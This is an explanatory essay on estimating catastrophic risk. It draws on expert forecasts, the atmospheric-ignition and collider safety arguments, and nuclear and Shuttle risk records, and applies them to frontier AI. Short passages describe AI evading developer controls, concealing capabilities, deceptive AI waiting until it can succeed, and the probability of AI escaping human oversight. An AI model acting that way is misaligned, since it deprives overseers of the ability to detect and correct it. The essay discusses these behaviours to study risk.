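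These results are impressive, but the questions were very different from questions about extinction. In the previous season, a typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Such questions have an answer within months, and there are enough of them to distinguish skill from luck.

Scores on ordinary questions also barely reflect disagreements about rare disasters. ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and GPT-4.5, released in 2025, scored 0.101. If two forecasters give a disaster probabilities of 0.1% and 1%, and it doesn't happen, their scores on that question are 0.000001 and 0.0001. This tenfold disagreement changes the score by only about a thousandth of GPT-4.5's average. A forecaster could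 therefore rank first while badly misjudging the probability of every rare catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless begun to use AI to forecast catastrophic risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026, the median was a 6% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

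### How likely people think extinction is

The table compares the dashboard's figures with those from the 2022 tournament and from the institute's expert panel, which answered in May and June 2026. "Catastrophe" means that at least about 10% of the world's population dies.

| Group | AI-caused event | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.38% |
| Experts on the risks in question, 2022 | Extinction | – | 3% |
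| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.3% | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.47% | 12.3% |

In 2022, the experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The experts' estimate may partly reflect the organisers' background material, which listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk. Four of those were exactly 5%, so some participants may have been reluctant to give a very different number. The superforecasters may have known too little about AI.

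Individual estimates can be much higher. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk later describes this as a forecast for 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036.

Forecasts differ partly because they define catastrophe differently. The panel that gave the 0.3% in the table was considering the deaths of some 800 million people. In a study by MIT researchers, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, that study counted anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a run of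 expensive cyberattacks could qualify.

No row in the table covers every kind of existential catastrophe. Anyone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance should give extinction no more than that, because extinction would also meet the threshold for catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of humanity. But people could permanently lose control of their future without mass deaths, so the probability of existential catastrophe could be higher than 5%.

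Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI made in podcast interviews, and found that they differed mainly in their forecasts and their claims about cause and effect. For example, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current AI can do, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. More discussion doesn't reliably resolve such disagreements. An earlier project brought small groups of opposing experts together for months, and their views hardly converged.

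### Using the estimates

Shendruk objects that extinction percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is a good reason to distrust their precision, but a lack of data doesn't make the risk small, and governments still have to make decisions about AI. Estimates can help if the whole range supports the same decision. For example, a safety measure that halved the risk of extinction this century would justify a very large budget whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. With 8 billion people alive, it would save about 15 million lives on average at the lower risk and 120 million at the higher.

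Other decisions depend on whose estimate of the risk one believes. Suppose a ban on advanced AI would remove the risk completely but cause 50 million deaths by delaying medical advances. If the risk is 0.38%, the ban would save about 30 million lives on average and do more harm than good. If the risk is 3%, it would save 240 million. People may still support restrictions without agreeing on a number. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

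The true risk must not exceed a sound bound if the bound's assumptions hold. The usual survey figure is a median, so if a regulator took the experts' 3% as an upper limit, about half of those experts would consider the limit too low.

The regulator could take the highest answer instead, as in Bengio and colleagues' cautious committee. But if one expert in eighty says 50%, the bound is 50%, which would rule out almost everything. Even that bound holds only if at least one expert's estimate is correct or too high, and convening a panel doesn't prove that. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams with the same data made similar predictions, and for a few families, every team's predictions were poor.

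## Two earlier assurances against global catastrophe: atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

Since the 1940s, physicists have twice had to decide whether an experiment could destroy all life on Earth. Both times they relied on calculations instead of a panel's opinions, and the experiment went ahead. These are the closest precedents for a scientific assurance about humanity's survival.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

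During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller reportedly calculated that an atomic explosion might set off runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, estimated that the first bomb wouldn't create the necessary conditions. But according to Physics Today, nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so project leaders Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure.

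Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first test. Their report, known as LA-602, compares two rates. When nitrogen nuclei in very hot air fuse, they release energy, which heats the surrounding air. Some of that energy goes to electrons, which radiate it away, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can't spread if, at every temperature T,

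energy gained from fusion at T < energy lost to radiation at T.

Checking this condition replaces simulating everything that could happen, as with the ball that can't roll out of its bowl. Nobody knew the true fusion rate, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated it. In their most pessimistic version, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they touched. This makes the argument an early attempt at a sound over-approximation.

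The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but just above 100 billion degrees the safety factor (losses divided by gains) fell to about 1.6. Most of the reassurance came from the difficulty of reaching that temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could do so. By the report's figures, heating enough air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy by colliding with light.

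The report still left open a "distant" possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Bethe made a separate argument in a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. He compared the material around a bomb with the inside of stars, where nuclear reactions are more frequent. Even there, reactions between protons and carbon are so slow that the Sun would take several million years to use up its carbon. This argument doesn't require a complete list of the ways air could burn, but it assumes that conditions in a star favour fusion at least as much as those around a bomb.

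### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. LA-602 gives no probability, and Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

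Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, and that he considered a real risk of three in a million roughly the limit of what was acceptable in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers left out

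A later weapons test shows how a careful calculation by experts can fail. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

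Bravo's yield was two to four times the prediction. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy from fusion by as much, its safety factor of 1.6 would have disappeared, although the bombs of the time would still have been far too small to heat enough air. LA-602 was also better protected against such an error, because it exaggerated the reactions it considered, whereas the Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield accurately. But exaggerating the known reactions doesn't protect against a reaction that was left out.

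### What cosmic rays show about colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, after newspapers and magazines raised the possibility of a disaster, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considers three possibilities:

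- A collision could create a black hole that swallows the Earth.
- Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a collision could tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A collision could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself.

Jaffe and colleagues argue that established physics rules out all three. A dangerous strangelet, for instance, would require four conditions, each of which experts consider unlikely.

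Their other argument uses the natural record. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If nature has carried out N comparable collisions without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1/N, so the chance from n further collisions is at most about

n / N.

RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in nature without destabilizing empty space, so the bound on the probability that RHIC's collisions would do so is 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

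The strangelet bound is much less certain because the natural collisions are less similar to RHIC's. Iron nuclei have hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times without destroying it. But a cosmic ray arrives at enormous speed, so a strangelet it created would also be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet created there could be almost at rest. Depending on the assumptions, the Moon's survival limits the risk over RHIC's ten years to between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000, but under the most pessimistic assumptions it gives no useful limit.

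Three physicists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to avoid this problem by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually end up in new stars and destroy them in supernova-like explosions. Because supernovae are rare, the physicists could bound the risk at 2 in 100 million over ten years. The bound fails if strangelets live long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before reaching a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes, though none affected the theoretical case against strangelets.

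Jaffe and colleagues respond that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily bad physics. They had to exclude some possibilities to prove anything useful, just as the engineers had to choose a range for their machine's rate of warming. Their exclusions seem reasonable, but they make the assurance from the natural record depend on theory.

### How small the risk has to be

Kent's main criticism is that the physicists misjudged what their bounds meant. The CERN group concluded from its bound that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 in a billion per year adds up to 100% over that period, so the calculation is consistent with the Earth very probably being destroyed during it. The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the Brookhaven group removed such remarks and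 stated that it wasn't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again.

Kent suggests multiplying each bound on the risk by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the expected number of deaths. The CERN group's bound allows 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious of Brookhaven's revised bounds allows 60,000. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kent draws a comparison with British rules on radioactive waste to argue that the risk should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and lower still if future generations count.

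The leader of the CERN panel called this multiplication "absurd". Others proposed accepting any risk smaller than that of extinction from an asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion per year. Kent answers that a company that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. That is persuasive, but his calculation deliberately treats the bound as the actual risk, to test whether the bound alone is reassuring enough. He acknowledges that the actual risk is zero if current theory is correct.

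### Evidence from a planet that survived

The Earth's long history does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, though people often infer this, as Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Suppose that only one planet in a million survives long enough for intelligent life to evolve. Any observers will live on one of the surviving planets, so they will see a history without such an event, however common these events are.

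One remedy is to use evidence from objects whose destruction would still have left people here to notice it. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter, and astronomers can see many very old stars. The collapse of empty space is harder to study because it would travel at the speed of light and destroy observers the moment it became visible.

For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. A collapse would destroy a region of space whether or not a planet had formed there. If collapses hit each region about once per billion years, a region would be e^4.1, or about 60, times more likely to last until year 5 billion than until year 9.1 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed much earlier than the Earth. Because the Earth formed so late, they conclude with 99.9% confidence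 that such catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years. Assuming that accelerators are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to trigger one, they estimate that the risk from accelerators is at most 10⁻¹² per year.

Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the argument from the Earth's age doesn't work for most of these dangers. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, so a constant rate of impacts wouldn't make early planets more common among those with observers. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which credits Kent with spotting loopholes, relies on the Earth's age mainly for the collapse of empty space. Kent also disputes the factor of a thousand, because the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions support only a factor of ten, which would make the limit 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

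Tegmark and Bostrom state that their bound doesn't generally apply to man-made disasters that become possible only with new technology. The survival of ancient stars is therefore no evidence about the risk from AI. AI hasn't caused human extinction so far, but this is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be left to observe it if it had.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turn the worry that a risk analysis may contain a crucial mistake into a formula. A calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The total risk is then

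P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 0.1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% if it does. The first term is about one in a billion. The second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, so the total risk is about ten thousand times the stated one. Even if the report had proved that the risk was zero, the total would still be one in 100,000. The table shows how the total depends on the other two numbers when the stated risk is one in a billion:

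| Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk, about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

Ord and colleagues look at how often experts make mistakes to estimate the chance of a flaw. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. The CERN group's argument has around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument did not account for observer selection.

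These comparisons are rough, since a drug chart isn't much like a physics paper. But physicists do change their minds about relevant theory. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that Frank Wilczek, one of the four Brookhaven reviewers, had explained why accelerators of that era couldn't produce black holes, and that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions.

The risk of catastrophe if a safety argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's larger machine, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept an expected toll of 1,000 deaths and that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000. The risk given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. They may be too pessimistic, because an arithmetic error in a paper about dying stars doesn't make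 a collider more likely to create a black hole. Jaffe and colleagues similarly point out that the assumptions that would invalidate their cosmic-ray bounds wouldn't make dangerous strangelets more likely.

The most effective way to reduce the risk from flaws is to add independent arguments. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's black hole study, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), for providing three layers:

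1. Several theories predict that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge either. Cosmic rays would then already have created charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, with no apparent harm.
3. If it were stable and neutral, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or grow so fast that similar black holes would have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see.

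As with the lift's two brakes, this works well only if the layers don't share a weakness, such as an error in a theory that all three rely on. Ord and colleagues also recommend having separate groups repeat the calculations, and setting a team that looks for dangers against one that tries to assess them objectively. Machine-checked proofs could remove most errors in calculation, but they wouldn't have revealed that the Castle Bravo model omitted lithium-7.

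The formula also makes some safety standards look unattainable. If a safety argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, meeting Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would require the risk to be below one in a trillion even when the argument is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC study, mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, but that physicists have published no such figure. A probability that small is almost no guide to the total risk, because the argument behind it could be wrong.

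### How AI differs

The physicists had well-tested laws that limited what could happen. Because energy is conserved, a single comparison of energy gains and losses could cover many possible explosions. No comparable law limits what AI systems and societies can do to each other. The physicists could also look at stars and the Moon, where similar events had occurred naturally for billions of years, but there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI.

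An error in LA-602 would most likely have left the atmosphere as safe as before, but a capable AI system with harmful goals, or a person using one, could search for whatever a safety argument had overlooked and exploit it. In the formula, the risk given a flaw could therefore be much higher for AI than for a collider. If it were 10% instead of 0.1%, the same 0.1% chance of a flaw would contribute a hundred times as much risk.

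An assessment of AI would also need repeating, because developers keep releasing new models and users keep finding new uses for them. The physicists assessed particular bombs and colliders whose basic physics stayed the same.

For now, few people claim that the risk from AI is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are much higher than that, although they rest on contested expert judgement. If someone already puts the risk at 5%, a small chance that their reasoning is flawed hardly changes the total. The formula matters most when a developer or regulator presents a very low figure as a reason to go ahead.

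### The "Compton constant"

Tegmark has proposed that AI companies make such a calculation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three students, defines the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The paper studies how reliably weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, and proposes using the results to estimate this probability. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's own calculation gave 90% for a highly advanced AI. He said it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it", and hoped that calculations from several companies would create political pressure for shared safety rules.

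The name is awkward because Compton's number probably never came from a calculation. The number also varies between retellings. Tegmark's paper, which calls the story apocryphal, gives the threshold as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. PC Gamer gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

The proposal has merit because a published calculation would let other researchers check a company's assumptions, which they cannot do if the company reports only that it feels confident. *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly argues for using rough probabilities, because refusing to act until better ones exist is also a choice. But the calculation would produce an estimate that depends on a model of AI oversight, and a low estimate would need the same correction for possible flaws as one in a collider report.

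A single calculation also covers only one attempt to control an AI system. Tegmark's paper notes that if the attempts continue, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially, just as the chance of survival does when the yearly risk is constant.

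## Risk management: its record in nuclear power and spaceflight and its use for frontier AI

Nuclear and rocket engineers can't rule out disaster with a law of physics, so they rely on risk management. Frontier AI companies now borrow many of these methods, which have a long record that includes some serious underestimates of risk.

### Estimating failures that almost never happen

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often meltdowns will occur without waiting for them to happen. They calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of the parts involved, such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to measure.

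A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through its possible causes. Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main cooling stops and the backup also fails, and the backup fails if its pump or power supply fails. Say, with invented numbers, that the main cooling stops once in ten years, and the backup's pump and power supply each fail 1 time in 1,000. The backup then fails about 2 times in 1,000, so the yearly chance of overheating is 1/10 × 2/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. An event tree works forwards from a failure through the barriers that might contain it. If the containment building fails in one overheating accident out of ten, the yearly chance of a radioactive release is 1 in 50,000.

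The result can be badly wrong if the tree is incomplete. Suppose a flood disables both the main cooling and the backup once in 1,000 years. Adding the flood to the tree raises the yearly chance of overheating about sixfold, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 830.

Engineers use safety margins to allow for such gaps. A designer might make a bridge strong enough for twice the heaviest expected load. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) proposes a similar margin for probabilities. If experience suggests that a new system's true risk is about five times the calculated risk, and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the calculated risk should be no more than 1 in 5,000.

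To decide when a risk has been reduced enough, British safety regulation uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that those responsible for a risk may accept what remains once reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a new valve would prevent one death on average over a plant's lifetime. If a regulator values preventing a death at £2 million and treats a cost of more than ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the company has to fit the valve unless it costs more than £20 million.

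### Predicted and observed core melts

The Reactor Safety Study (1975) was the first full modern assessment of this kind. It predicted that a US reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Benjamin and colleagues compare this with the worldwide record of three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011) in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction.

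The comparison depends on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one event or three. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) therefore gives a total of three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. The number of accidents is also very small, and even if the predicted rate had been exactly right worldwide, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years. Finally, the prediction was for American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design.

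The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known type of risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the study had not considered, and Chernobyl's operators made errors of a kind that risk analyses of the time left out. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. So the study was roughly right about how often the kinds of accident it modelled would happen, but two of the three accidents were of other kinds.

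*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) is more critical, reporting that almost all statistical studies have found that such assessments dramatically underestimate the risk of nuclear accidents. For events costing more than a billion dollars, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* estimates that they understate the risk by a factor of about 100.

In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) trace part of the bias to the calculation, which can't represent the dependence between the events that start an accident and the systems that should stop it. At Fukushima, for example, the earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. The paper also argues that nobody can directly observe how prone reactors are to core damage. Every reactor is somewhat different,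 so even a reliable worldwide average wouldn't establish the risk at a particular plant.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's record is easier to interpret, because NASA flew the same few vehicles 135 times and lost two of them, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's management testified that the chance of an accident was 1 in 100,000, according to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. At that rate, NASA could have expected one loss in about 270 years of daily launches. The paper argues that NASA had given up risk analysis during the Apollo programme because the estimates were disturbingly high and might have worried the public, and that this led to an unnecessarily dangerous Shuttle design.

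Accounts of the early estimate vary. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* (1996) gives it as 1 in 10,000, citing NASA's director of Shuttle operations. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience and NASA's newest risk model to recalculate what the risk had been at each stage of the program.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight |
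|---|---|
| NASA management before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA's pre-Challenger estimate, as an official recalled it in 1996 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two early risk analyses | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000; 1 in 35 |
| Study just after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
| First flight, recalculated in hindsight | 1 in 12 |
| Actual losses over 135 flights | About 1 in 68 |

The recalculated figure also comes from a model, but it fits the record reasonably well. A risk of 1 in 12 per flight implies about two losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA had one. One of the two early analyses was close to the eventual loss rate and the other was far too optimistic, so a formal method doesn't guarantee a good answer.

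The Shuttle didn't become steadily safer with experience. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank and more debris began to strike the vehicle. A piece of that foam destroyed Columbia, and the changes that followed cut the risk by about 35%.

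Other rockets also became more reliable after failures. In its first year, the American Thor rocket failed in five out of ten launches. Engineers replaced the unreliable parts for its successor, Delta, whose initial risk was about what its known dangers implied. The Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, had an initial risk about ten times what its known dangers implied. Across the vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the chance of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed the cause of each failure.

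### How much testing can show

The space shuttle flew 24 successful missions before the Challenger accident. If each flight had a 1 in 12 chance of failure, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 12%, so NASA was lucky, but not extremely lucky.

A simple rule gives the most that a clean record can show. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since with any higher p such a good record would be even less likely. For large n, the bound is approximately

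3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The Shuttle's 24 successes gave a bound of about 12%, which is consistent with a risk of 1 in 12 and far too high to support a claim of 1 in 100,000. In his appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman noted that confirming such a low probability would take an inordinate number of tests, whereas a higher one would soon show up as troubles and near failures.

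Software for airliners has to meet even stricter standards. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive. But the paper shows that if someone with no prior view of a program's reliability watches it run for t hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the program would first have to run without failure in testing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

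*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion for a program that may fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testing one copy would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first and those that rarely cause failures remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

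Other kinds of evidence add less than one might hope. If a development method has produced ten good programs out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of not being good, which is far more than one in a billion. They thought that proofs might eventually provide "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problems for which proofs did so. The verified kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert have since come much closer to that level of assurance.

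Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. AI companies can likewise run millions of test prompts quickly. But the results apply only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers look for inputs that nobody has tested. Even a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day if users send a model a billion requests a day.

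### No failures to learn from

There are very few useful trials for estimating the risk of human extinction. If each year that humanity has survived alongside advanced AI counts as a trial without a failure, ten such years would give an upper bound of about 26% on the annual probability of extinction. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that nobody would be left to record a failure. Future years may also be more dangerous than past ones, because the AI systems will be different.

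Other industries became safer by investigating their accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that irreversible or global harm would remove this feedback. If the first estimate of a reactor's risk is ten times too low, the industry finds out from accidents and can correct it, but the same error in an estimate of extinction risk could go unnoticed until it was too late to correct.

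Analysts can instead study precursors, which are less harmful events that often come before a catastrophe. Examples for AI include a model that gets around its developer's controls during a test, one that conceals what it can do, and a cyberattack in which AI did most of the work. An event tree can then connect the precursors to the outcome. Suppose that AI systems evade controls 20 times a year, 1 in 100 of these incidents leads to a lasting loss of control over the system, and 1 in 1,000 of those ends in existential catastrophe. The yearly risk is

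20 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 5,000.

Developers can count the incidents, and experiments might help estimate the 1 in 100 figure, but the 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess. If that last figure were 1 in 10, the yearly risk would be 2%.

Precursors also help only if people notice them and respond. Engineers had found damage to the Shuttle's rubber seals after several flights before the Challenger accident, and foam had struck Shuttles many times before a strike destroyed Columbia. NASA kept flying in both cases. A deceptive AI system might also avoid causing visible incidents until it could succeed, and gradual disempowerment might not produce anything that people recognised as an incident.

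### Capability thresholds and risk models

Most frontier AI companies manage their largest risks through capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

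Thresholds are practical because companies can test what a model does. But as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a capability is only a source of risk. The harm also depends on who wants to use the model, what they target and which defences they meet. Their alternative is close to the nuclear industry's method and has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main ways in which harm could occur.
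2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that could show how much AI helps.
5. Ask experts how each indicator would change the estimates.
6. Combine the estimates into an overall risk.

The expected yearly damage from cyberattacks can be estimated by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $400 million. Because experts give a range for each input, a computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges and calculates how often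 the damage exceeds a given amount. The result might be a 10% chance of losing more than $1 billion.

A model like this makes disagreements visible and produces predictions that can turn out wrong, which is harder with a phrase like "significant uplift". But it is based on less data than a model of a reactor, whose engineers have decades of records on pumps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm caused by AI is scarce, and they have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks. They hope it will also work for loss of control, but don't claim that it covers diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption to the labour market. Gradual disempowerment seems to be a harm of that type.

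### Safety cases and how sure anyone is of them

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller claims and supports these with evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries later adopted them. For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues identify three usual arguments: the model isn't capable of the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it.

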